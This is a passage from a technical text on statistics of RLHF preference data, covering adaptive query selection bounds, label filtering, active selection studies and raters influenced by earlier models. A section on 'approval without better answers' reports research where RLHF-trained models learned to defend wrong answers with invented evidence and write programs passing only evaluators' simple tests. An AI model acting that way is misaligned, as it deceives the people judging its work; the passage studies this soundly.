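| $B$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| $A$, $B$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $A$, $A$ | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected share of wins for $A$ is $0.25\times0.5+0.25\times1=0.375$, although every label was a fair coin flip. It is below 0.5 because a second label can offset a first win for $A$, but no second label is collected after a first loss. Asking again only when $A$ loses would give 0.625.

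The bias shrinks if each step collects more labels. With 100 labels first, and 100 more only if $A$ is ahead, the expected share is 0.490. But if a rule stops collecting labels for a response after one bad result, that response's low estimate is never corrected.

If the developer applies the original rule to 1,000 evenly matched pairs, the average of the separate shares will be near 0.375. But the developer can expect 1,500 labels, of which 750 favour $A$, so the pooled share will be near 0.5. The bias therefore matters most when each response has its own free score, and much less when all the pairs inform one shared weight.

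The noise terms $V_i$ from the linear proof behave the same way. Their sum is $-0.5$ if $A$ loses at once, 0 if $A$ wins and then loses, and 1 if $A$ wins twice, and its average is zero. But given that the final list contains only one query, $A$ must have lost and $V_1$ must be $-0.5$. A proof that conditions on the full list of queries therefore fails.

### Martingales

The remedy is to condition on the past instead of the full list. Write $\mathcal H_{i-1}$ for all the queries and labels before the $i$-th query, and assume that

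$$P(z_i=1\mid\mathcal H_{i-1},q_i)=\sigma\big(r^\star(x_i,A_i)-r^\star(x_i,B_i)\big),$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward. Earlier labels may influence the choice of query in any way, but once a rater sees the query, the label has the same preference probability as it would have had at the start.

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is the standard example. The gambler may raise the stakes after a loss or switch tables after a win, but each bet still has an expected gain of zero. Under the assumption above, the running sum $V_1+\dots+V_n$ is a martingale, and the choice of the next query may depend on earlier answers just as the gambler's choice of table may depend on earlier bets.

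The assumption about labels is still strong. In the earlier example of a single rater with a permanent rate of 0.9 or 0.3, one label for $A$ raised the probability of another from 0.6 to 0.75, so the preference probability depended on past labels. Drift also violates the assumption. A martingale argument allows for adaptively chosen queries, but it does not solve the problems caused by a small labeler pool or changing tastes.

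### The likelihood-ratio proof

Suppose there are $N$ candidate reward models, one of which is $r^\star$. Let $p_r(z\mid q)$ be the probability that candidate $r$ gives to label $z$ on query $q$. The likelihood ratio of $r$ to the truth after $n$ comparisons is

$$W_n(r)=\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{p_r(z_i\mid q_i)}{p_{r^\star}(z_i\mid q_i)}.$$

The selection rule cancels out of this formula because, given the earlier queries and answers, the probability of choosing a particular query is the same whichever candidate is true. The developer can therefore keep using the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss, and only the claim about the accuracy of the resulting estimate needs a new proof.

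Each new comparison multiplies the ratio by one factor. Given the past and the query, the expected value of that factor is

$$\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}p_{r^\star}(z\mid q_i)\,\frac{p_r(z\mid q_i)}{p_{r^\star}(z\mid q_i)}=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}p_r(z\mid q_i)=1,$$

so $W_n(r)$ is a martingale that starts at 1. For instance, if the true preference probability is 0.5 and a wrong candidate has 0.8, the factor is 1.6 when $A$ wins and 0.4 when it loses. Under the rule that asks again only if $A$ wins, the final ratio is 0.4, 0.64 or 2.56, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its expected value is exactly 1, even though the expected share of wins is only 0.375.

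A quantity that is never negative and has expected value 1 rarely becomes large. Ville's inequality makes this precise for the whole sequence:

$$P\big(W_n(r)\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some }n\big)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, consider a gambler who starts with 1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the expected final wealth is at most 1, which means the chance of reaching 20 is at most $1/20$.

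Setting $\alpha=\delta/N$ and adding up the failure probabilities of all the candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no wrong candidate's log-likelihood ever exceeds the truth's by more than $\log(N/\delta)$. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, that margin is 16.8.

One still has to show that bad candidates fall behind, and taking square roots does this. The expected square root of the $i$-th factor is

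$$\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}\sqrt{p_r(z\mid q_i)\,p_{r^\star}(z\mid q_i)}=1-h_i^2(r).$$

Here $h_i^2(r)$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two label distributions, which is zero if $r$ and $r^\star$ agree on the query and grows as they diverge. Dividing each square root by $1-h_i^2(r)$ restores an expected value of 1, so Ville's inequality applies again. Since $-\log(1-h^2)\ge h^2$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

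$$\frac12\log W_n(r)+\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2(r)\le\log\frac N\delta$$

for every candidate and every $n$. The maximum-likelihood candidate $\hat r$ fits the labels at least as well as the truth, so $\log W_n(\hat r)$ is not negative and

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^2(\hat r)\le\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The squared error in a preference probability is at most $2h^2$, so the root-mean-square error over the queries asked is at most $\sqrt{2\log(N/\delta)/n}$. For $N=10^6$ candidates, $n=10{,}000$ comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.058.

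The same proof would give the same bound if the queries were fixed in advance and the labels independent, so adaptive selection does not weaken this bound. However, the bound averages over the queries in the data. If the queries were i.i.d., one could also bound the error on new queries from the same distribution, but when the selection rule keeps changing, there is no fixed distribution for new queries to come from.

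Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same ingredients to estimate a language model's average accuracy on a benchmark while choosing which questions to ask. For each possible accuracy, they multiply factors whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 if that accuracy is correct. They discard any value whose product reaches $1/\alpha$. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true accuracy with probability at least $1-\alpha$. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand, and can fail if the evaluator stops as soon as the result looks precise enough. Reward-model developers face the same problem when they collect labels until the validation results look good.

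### Self-normalized bounds for linear rewards

A linear reward model has infinitely many candidate weight vectors, so one can't add up failure probabilities one by one. Let $u_i$ again be the feature difference of the $i$-th query, now with length at most 1, and let

$$U_n=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^{\top}.$$

For any fixed vector $c$, the quantity

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n (c^{\top}u_i)V_i-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n(c^{\top}u_i)^2\Big)$$

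never increases in expectation from one step to the next, because $V_i$ has mean zero given the past and never exceeds 1 in size. This replaces the product formula in the earlier proof, which needed independent labels and a fixed list of queries. Averaging over $c$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $I/\lambda$ preserves the property, and Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $n$ at once,

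$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n V_iu_i\Big\|_{U_n^{-1}}^2\le 2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det U_n}{\det(\lambda I)}.$$

Statisticians call this a self-normalized bound, because it measures the total noise relative to the queries that produced it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the corresponding limit on errors in score differences. If $\theta^\star$ is no longer than $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every round $n$ and every query with feature difference $u$,

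$$|u^{\top}(\hat\theta_n-\theta^\star)|\le\frac{c_0}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt\lambda\,W+\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det U_n}{\det(\lambda I)}}\right)\sqrt{u^{\top}U_n^{-1}u},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve and $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. The last factor is small for directions that past queries tested often and large for directions they neglected, so it can also serve as a rule for choosing the next query.

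The logarithm of the determinants is at most $d\log(1+n/(d\lambda))$, whereas the bound for fixed queries had a term of order $d$. With 100 features, 10,000 comparisons, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the inner square root divided by $\sqrt n$ is at most 0.22, compared with 0.12 for fixed queries. Allowing for adaptive selection at every step therefore almost doubles this part of the guaranteed error.

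When data arrive in rounds, a developer could avoid the logarithm by using only the latest round. Given the earlier rounds, the queries in that round are fixed before their labels arrive, so the ordinary bound applies. But if the 10,000 comparisons came in ten equal rounds, the bound for the last round alone would be 0.37, so pooling all ten under the martingale bound is better.

Refitting a reward model from scratch after each comparison is slow. Li and colleagues instead update the weights once per comparison, balancing the new comparison's loss against the distance from the previous estimate. They measure this distance with a matrix that accumulates the curvature of past losses, so they don't need to keep old comparisons in memory. For active selection, this reduces the total computation from order $n^2\log n$ to order $n$. For a fixed dataset, using the accumulated curvature also improves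 their guarantee, which then scales at worst with the square root of $1/\gamma$ rather than with $1/\gamma$ itself. If score differences never exceed 2, this factor is at most 3.1 instead of 9.5.

Lin and colleagues give a bound of the same form for wide neural networks, with differences in the network's gradients in place of feature differences and an added error term. They derive it for fully connected networks and argue that it extends to transformers. The matrix $U_n$ contains no labels, so their algorithm can add each selected pair to its version of the matrix before anyone has judged that pair. It does this so that the next pair in the same batch tests something different.

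### Labels removed after the fact

These proofs cover queries chosen based on earlier labels, but not data in which a comparison is kept or dropped based on its own label.

Suppose a company gets two independent labels for each query and discards the query if they disagree, on the theory that disputed pairs are noisy. If the preference probability for $A$ is $p$, its share among the surviving labels is

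$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which turns 0.6 into 0.69. The log-odds exactly double, so every fitted score difference converges to twice its true value. The ranking of the responses survives, but the reward model becomes overconfident, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

Filtering labels by an earlier model's scores is worse. Suppose two responses are equally good, but an earlier reward model scores $A$ higher, and the company discards half of the labels for $B$ as likely mistakes. $A$ then wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted difference converges to 0.69 instead of 0. In the likelihood-ratio proof, the factor for a candidate that gives $A$ probability 0.8 has expected value $1.6\times\tfrac23+0.4\times\tfrac13=1.2$ instead of 1, so the ratio is no longer a martingale.

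The company could safely collect more labels on the disputed pairs as long as it keeps the old ones, because earlier labels then affect only which query comes next.

### Misspecified models and missing pairs

The likelihood-ratio proof also assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If it isn't, the closest fit depends on how often each query appears, and under adaptive selection those frequencies may depend on chance variation in the first few labels. In the cycle of 80% preferences described earlier, making one pair rare determined which response ranked first. If a rule rarely queries whichever pair looks settled after a few dozen labels, there would be no single fit for the estimates to converge to. Two teams could follow that rule with the same population of raters and rank different responses first, however many labels they collected.

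Even a correct model needs enough variety in its queries. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves consistency for adaptive comparisons when a finite number of items each have their own score. The paper studies educational assessment, where teachers compare pieces of student work. The proof subtracts the expected value of the log-likelihood ratio at each step and treats the result as a martingale. The proof also requires every pair to keep a positive share of the comparisons in the long run.

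Some selection rules may not meet this requirement. In simulations with 15 items and 450 comparisons, a rule that always selected the most uncertain pair used only 49% of the possible pairs. KG-SSR, which selects pairs to separate the items' estimated scores as clearly as possible, used 66%. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised these figures to 72% and 81%. Coverage remained incomplete because 90 random choices are too few to cover all 105 pairs, but in the long run random choices give every pair a positive share of the comparisons.

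The greedy rules nevertheless recovered the ranking about as well as the versions with random exploration, or slightly better. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the difference between $A$ and $C$ follows from the differences between $A$ and $B$ and between $B$ and $C$, so raters don't have to compare every pair. It is enough that information accumulates about every score difference, which is less than the proof requires. But the outcomes in this test were simulated from the Bradley-Terry model. With real raters, comparing $A$ and $C$ directly may be the only way to discover that the model is wrong.

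Jayasinghe and colleagues also conclude that two other rules satisfy the condition without exploration, because those rules covered 99% of pairs. This conclusion does not follow, since covering a pair once in 450 comparisons does not guarantee it a positive share of comparisons in the long run.

Reward models score responses by shared features, so the untested directions described earlier are the greater danger for them. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the uncertainty in such a direction does not shrink.

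### Test sets from selected data

If a developer selects training queries actively and sets aside a random tenth of the records for testing, those records measure performance on the kind of query that the rule tends to select. Suppose half of user traffic consists of close pairs, where the better response is preferred with probability 0.6, and half consists of clear pairs, where that probability is 0.9. A reward model that always picks the better response predicts the preference correctly 75% of the time on this traffic. If the selection rule makes 90% of the data close pairs, the same model scores 63% on the held-out tenth. If it makes 90% of the data clear pairs, the model scores 87%.

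Splitting the data into training and test sets can also leak information. Suppose the rule is to ask again only if $A$ wins, and the first label is in the test set while the second is in the training set. The presence of the second query then reveals that $A$ won the first comparison. A separate set of randomly drawn queries, whose labels are never used for selection, avoids both problems. Importance weighting can correct the mix of queries if the developer recorded the selection probabilities and every relevant query had some chance of selection, but it does not remove the leak.

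### Close pairs or clear ones

The advice on which queries to select conflicts. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for close pairs. Their task is to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed pool, using as few labels as possible and assuming that no pair is exactly tied. Standard designs reduce the widest confidence interval, but a wide interval that lies entirely above zero already settles which response is better. A narrower interval that includes zero does not. Their design therefore chooses the share of labels $\lambda_u$ for each pair by minimizing

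$$\max_u\;\frac{\|u\|_{H^{-1}}}{|u^{\top}\theta^\star|},\qquad H=\sum_u\lambda_u\,\sigma'(u^{\top}\theta^\star)\,uu^{\top}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's score difference, and the denominator is the size of that difference.

The design can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If ten pairs have unrelated features, and nine have a score difference of 2 while one has a difference of 0.2, the design gives about 83% of the labels to the close pair. An equal split would need roughly eight times as many labels to settle all ten with the same confidence. In practice the true differences are unknown, so the algorithm must estimate them as it collects labels. Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the best possible, where the constant depends on how large score differences can be.

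The confidence interval they start from assumes a fixed design, which adaptively chosen queries violate unless the analysis treats each batch separately. They say their approach does not depend on that particular interval, and a self-normalized one would be a natural alternative. A bigger reservation is that most of the labels in the example go toward ranking two responses that raters can barely tell apart, and a developer may not care about that ranking.

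*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models supplied candidate responses. A group of small networks predicted each response's score and the uncertainty in it, a selection rule chose two responses, and a large language model judged them. The labels from each batch updated the predictions for the next. The team then trained an ordinary reward model on the dataset from each selection rule and tested it on RewardBench 2. Using a separate benchmark avoids the problem with test sets described above. The starting model scored 0.290.

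| Selection rule | What it selects | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible quality gap | +0.339 |
| DRTS | one response that looks good and one that looks bad, with some randomness | +0.312 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain outcome probability | +0.297 |
| Random | any two responses | +0.278 |
| MaxMinLCB | a strong response and its closest challenger | +0.230 |
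| DTS | two responses that both look best, with some randomness | +0.224 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant. By that standard, both rules that select for wide gaps beat random selection, and InfoMax falls just short of doing so. The two rules designed to find the best response did worse than random selection. They often paired two strong responses, which may have left the reward model with little to learn from.

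The headline saving applies only partly to reward models. The paper's figure of one sixth comes from language models trained with DPO, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected comparisons than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match the full dataset collected without active selection. On two of the four prompt collections, the original datasets produced better reward models than the new rules did. The judge was a language model that scored each response separately, so the results may not hold for human raters, who compare responses directly and disagree with one another.

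The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The information a label provides about the weights is $\sigma'(d)\,uu^{\top}$, where $d$ is the score difference and $u$ is the feature difference. If $u$ has the same length for every pair, close pairs are the most informative, because the slope $\sigma'$ is largest at $d=0$. But responses with similar scores often have similar features. If the score depends on a single feature, $d$ is proportional to $u$, and the information about that feature's weight is proportional to $d^2\sigma'(d)$. This peaks at a score difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A label on such a pair is about 44 times as informative as one on a pair with a difference of 0.2. When the model is misspecified, the choice of pairs also affects which response ranks first, as in the earlier example with the misspelled name.

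Random selection can work better than the theory might suggest. Hsu and Shekhar found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules on benchmark questions. They note that their intervals narrow more slowly when the predicted chance that the model answers each question correctly is inaccurate, and when the selection rule is very unlikely to choose some questions. A reward model early in training also makes inaccurate predictions, so a developer who selects queries actively has good reason to keep choosing some at random.

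## Raters influenced by earlier models

The martingale argument allows the choice of the next query to depend on earlier labels, but it requires raters' preference probability for any given query to stay the same throughout. That probability can change if the raters use a language model trained on earlier labels. After months of reading one assistant's answers, they may come to expect answers of that tone and length and judge the next comparisons accordingly.

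### A preference probability that depends on earlier outputs

Let $e_i$ stand for the model outputs that the rater of the $i$-th comparison has already seen. The preference probability becomes

$$P(z_i=1\mid\mathcal H_{i-1},q_i,e_i)=\sigma\big(r(x_i,A_i;e_i)-r(x_i,B_i;e_i)\big).$$

The labels in $\mathcal H_{i-1}$ trained the models that wrote those outputs, so $e_i$ depends on those labels. In a linear reward model, each round $j$ then has its own weights $\theta_j^\star$, which depend on the labels from earlier rounds. Different early labels would have produced a different model and therefore different later preferences, whereas under ordinary drift preferences would follow the same path whatever labels the developer collected.

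The noise terms $V_i$ still average zero if one measures each label against its own round's probability, but the likelihood-ratio proof compares every candidate with a single fixed truth. Suppose exposure has raised the preference probability for $A$ from 0.5 to 0.6, and consider a candidate that gives $A$ probability 0.6. Each label multiplies that candidate's likelihood ratio to the original truth by 1.2 when $A$ wins and 0.8 when it loses, so the expected factor is $1.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.4=1.04$ instead of 1. After 1,000 such labels, the candidate's log-likelihood typically exceeds that of the original truth by about 20, more than the margin of 16.8 that the earlier bound allowed for a million candidates.

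The final estimate can also depend on chance in the first round of labelling. Suppose people who have not used a model prefer a formal answer to a casual one with probability 0.5. A company collects 1,000 labels, trains a model to write only in the style that won, and releases it. Using the model moves raters' preference probability by 0.1 toward that style. Each later label then favours the formal answer with probability 0.6 if formal answers won the first round, even narrowly, and 0.4 otherwise. The fitted score difference converges to 0.41 in the first case and −0.41 in the second. The later labels are i.i.d. in both cases, so testing them for dependence or drift would not reveal a problem.

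The effect depends heavily on how strongly training amplifies a small majority. Suppose the model instead wrote in each style in proportion to the votes so far. If $s$ is the share of votes for formal answers, the preference probability would be $0.4+0.2s$, and $s$ would converge to 0.5. The influence would increase the standard error by about 29% but leave the limit unchanged. The first version is probably closer to practice because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high-scoring responses, though the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens this push.

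A developer can still estimate what the current raters prefer. Given everything that happened before a round began, $\theta_j^\star$ is fixed, and the usual bounds apply to that round's labels if they are otherwise independent and exposure changes little during the round. The current raters' preferences are the right target for predicting what today's users will choose. To estimate the preferences of people who haven't seen the earlier models, the developer must recruit such people or assume something about the effect of exposure. In the example, the value is 0.6 or 0.4 for the current raters and 0.5 for people who haven't seen the earlier models.

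Earlier models could affect the labels by changing what raters like or believe, by supplying the labels through AI tools that raters use, or by becoming better at winning approval without giving better answers. The kinds of evidence for these three possibilities differ greatly.

### Changed tastes and beliefs

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which a hidden prompt steered to argue that social media is either good or bad.

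Sentences by writers with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group's to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still moved toward the assistant's view, though less than those who rushed.

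In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant had a small effect on survey answers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Few participants noticed the imbalance in the suggestions. Even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

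This is strong evidence that a model can shift its users' opinions without their noticing. But the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided and measured opinions minutes after the writing task. Writing an argument may also persuade people more than reading one, and raters mostly read.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended the work with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Neither warning participants beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift, so a note in the labelling instructions may not protect raters either.

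Those experiments concern opinions about public issues. The closest evidence of a change in what people want from an AI system comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two of its experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, and then talked for five minutes with a partner assigned at random. Those who talked to the chatbot became more willing to choose one, whether or not they had initially wanted one. In a 28-day study with 981 other participants, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

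Exclusions somewhat weaken the comparison in the two experiments. The analysis left out about 11% of the people assigned to a chatbot and roughly 22% of those assigned to share their experience with a person, so the remaining groups may differ for reasons other than their assignment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports broadly similar results after three weeks of use. If flattering answers can change how people experience interacting with others, they could plausibly change how a rater reacts to a blunt answer.

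None of these experiments had people choose between two chatbot answers before and after exposure. They make it likely that exposure changes some labels, but don't show how many or for how long.

### Labels made with AI tools

A rater can also have a model judge for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. A later paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), also examined how to stop this.

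The estimate may not carry over to comparisons. Choosing one of two answers takes a single click, so raters have less typing to avoid. But comparing two long answers carefully is slow, and pasting both into a chatbot takes seconds. Chatbots have also become far better since 2023, which could have raised the share. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result generalizes to tasks less suited to language models.

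Raters who rely on the same tool distort a reward model more than careless raters do. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.7, but 40% of raters paste the query into the same chatbot and follow its choice, which is always $B$. The probability that a rater chooses $A$ falls to $0.6\times0.7=0.42$, and the reward model ranks $B$ first. If those raters flipped coins instead, the probability would be 0.62, and the reward model would still rank $A$ first.

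The usual quality checks could make matters worse. Suppose the chatbot picks the more popular response on 80% of queries and the less popular one on the rest. Agreement between two random raters rises from 58% to 67%, although the pooled labels now favour the wrong response on a fifth of the queries. Raters who use the chatbot would also pass the repeat test for careless annotators, just as someone who always picks the longer response would.

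Raters who only consult an AI tool may be affected too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the system disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with descriptions from GPT-3.5. Descriptions that reinforced stereotypes increased the bias in people's choices, and descriptions that challenged them reversed it. The effect was very large. If one popular tool moves everyone who consults it in the same direction, recruiting more raters from the same workforce won't average out the shift.

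Asking raters to correct a draft judgement is a weak safeguard. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people could edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, but their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. Some of the drafts may already have been accurate, but a developer who sees only the final text cannot tell which ones were.

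### Approval without better answers

A model can also gain approval without any change in the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing. One task used questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other task was programming, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and compared the same language model before and after reinforcement learning. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging.

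For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

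| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Overall evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators spent about as much time on the later model's answers as on the earlier model's, so lack of effort does not explain their errors. The later model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and its faulty programs often passed every test a student wrote.

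Suppose half the answers are correct and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones. With the false positive rates in the first row, an approved answer is correct 63% of the time before training and 52% afterwards, so approval after training carries almost no information about correctness.

The theorems do not rule this out. The preference probability for any given query may stay fixed, and a reward model could estimate it consistently from queries chosen in rounds. But the later model writes the kind of responses for which approval and correctness differ, so approval becomes a worse guide to what the developer wants, even though the label still measures it accurately.

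Researchers dispute how well the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. Critics later examined the code and found that training had cut the passages to 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The reward models never saw the passage and could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. When they used a newer model that could fit the full passage, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too, both reward and accuracy rose.

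Wen's side replied that many training pipelines shorten text and that withholding the passage imitates an evaluator with no time to check it. That fairly describes some real supervision, but the paper presents its set-up as standard practice and does not mention either choice. The critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. When the critics put the shortened passages back into their improved set-up, accuracy was lower, but it did not drop during training as it had in the original. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have mattered as well as the missing text.

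The human data are still good evidence that optimizing a reward that can't check facts produces more convincing errors, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the relevant information. The question is still open for the programming task, where about 30% of problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit.

### The shift $f\delta$

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, is the most developed proposal for finding this kind of bias. It focuses on strain in raters, who may begin to favour responses that comfort them after reading distressing material for weeks. But its formula applies to any condition that moves labels in a consistent direction, including exposure to earlier models.

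Let $p_0(x)$ be the preference probability for a pair of responses to prompt $x$ without the condition, and suppose the condition changes it by $\delta(x)$. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters under the condition, the pooled probability is

$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta.$$

With $f=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, the shift is 3 percentage points. With 10,000 independent labels and a preference probability near 0.5, the standard error is 0.005, so the shift equals six standard errors. With a million labels, it equals 60 standard errors, because more labels shrink the standard error but not the shift. The value of $\delta$ is an illustration, although it happens to match the ten-point difference in Jakesch and colleagues' survey.

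Dependence among the raters does not change $f\delta$, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group. If each rater gives one label, the effective sample size is about 48 and the standard error is 0.07. A shift of 0.03 is less than half the standard error, so it would be hard to distinguish from noise, but the fitted reward model still contains it.

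The shift can grow during training. Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 raises the fitted score difference by 0.12. In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for leaving the original model, this increase multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is 3.3 for $\lambda=0.1$. When the condition is exposure to earlier models, the next round's raters see more of the favoured kind of response, which could raise both $f$ and $\delta$. Strain does not feed back in this way, because training the model does not make raters more tired.

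The paper makes five predictions about strain. They concern a response style it calls "survival level emotional authenticity", which offers immediate acknowledgement of feelings, unconditional validation and little redirection toward practical help.

| Prediction | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure gradient | The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation. |
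| Prompt category | Affected models show the style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on factual questions. |
| Divergence between models | Models with different raters and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts. |
| Validation over redirection | On distress prompts, affected models validate much more than they redirect. |
| Support over refusal | On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal. |

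Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about model outputs, which could follow the same pattern for other reasons. For example, a company that deliberately trained its assistant to comfort grieving users would produce much of the same pattern. The paper acknowledges this and says attributing the pattern to raters would require rater-level data or a controlled experiment.

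The proposed pilot would measure the style in three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o wrote some of the responses in that model's early training data and later judged its comparisons. If GPT-4o has the style, preference training could pass it on without any human rater, so the pilot is also relevant to influence from earlier models. But the pilot is a plan for testing the measuring instrument. The paper reports no measured effect on labels, and its values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation between raters are assumptions.

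As in the first prediction, raters who have read more of an earlier model's output should prefer responses in its style more often. A company that keeps rater identifiers and usage records could check this, although people who already like a model's style probably also use it more.

### Designs that could detect influence

The simplest check is to repeat anchor pairs, the fixed queries described earlier for detecting drift, and to include pairs that compare an early model's answer with a later one's. News, fashion or new instructions can also change the labels, so the design needs a comparison group of people who don't use the model during the same months.

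Having that group also reduces the number of labels needed. If exposure raises a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6, about 390 independent labels each from exposed and unexposed raters give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If only 30% of the raters are exposed, the probability in the pooled labels rises by 0.03, and detecting that change between two rounds takes about 4,400 labels in each round.

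Fresh panels of unexposed people provide the comparison group and a direct estimate of $p_0$. Unexposed people are getting harder to find. Nearly a third of the PRISM participants whom Kirk and colleagues recontacted were using language models daily, and people who still avoid chatbots probably differ from everyone else in other ways. It is more realistic to recruit people who haven't used one particular model, ideally before its release. Such a panel can reveal the influence of that model but not of chatbots in general.

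Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when raters choose which assistant to use. A developer could have half of a group of new raters use the current assistant for a week and the other half use an older one, then have both groups judge the same unlabelled pairs. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of using one assistant rather than the other, even if every rater has strong personal tastes. With 25 labels per rater and personal preference rates that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 raters per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 with the same 80% chance. With 1,000 labels per rater, about 16 per group would still be needed. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 340 raters per group with 25 labels each. A week may also be too short to reproduce the effect of a year of daily use.

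The same approach works for AI tools. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment that tested whether people who classified images with biased AI advice would repeat the system's errors once the advice was removed. A labelling company could randomly give some raters AI suggestions, withdraw them, and see whether the labels return to normal. Recording each rater's own answer before showing a suggestion would also provide a label uninfluenced by AI, as long as the rater hasn't already asked another chatbot.

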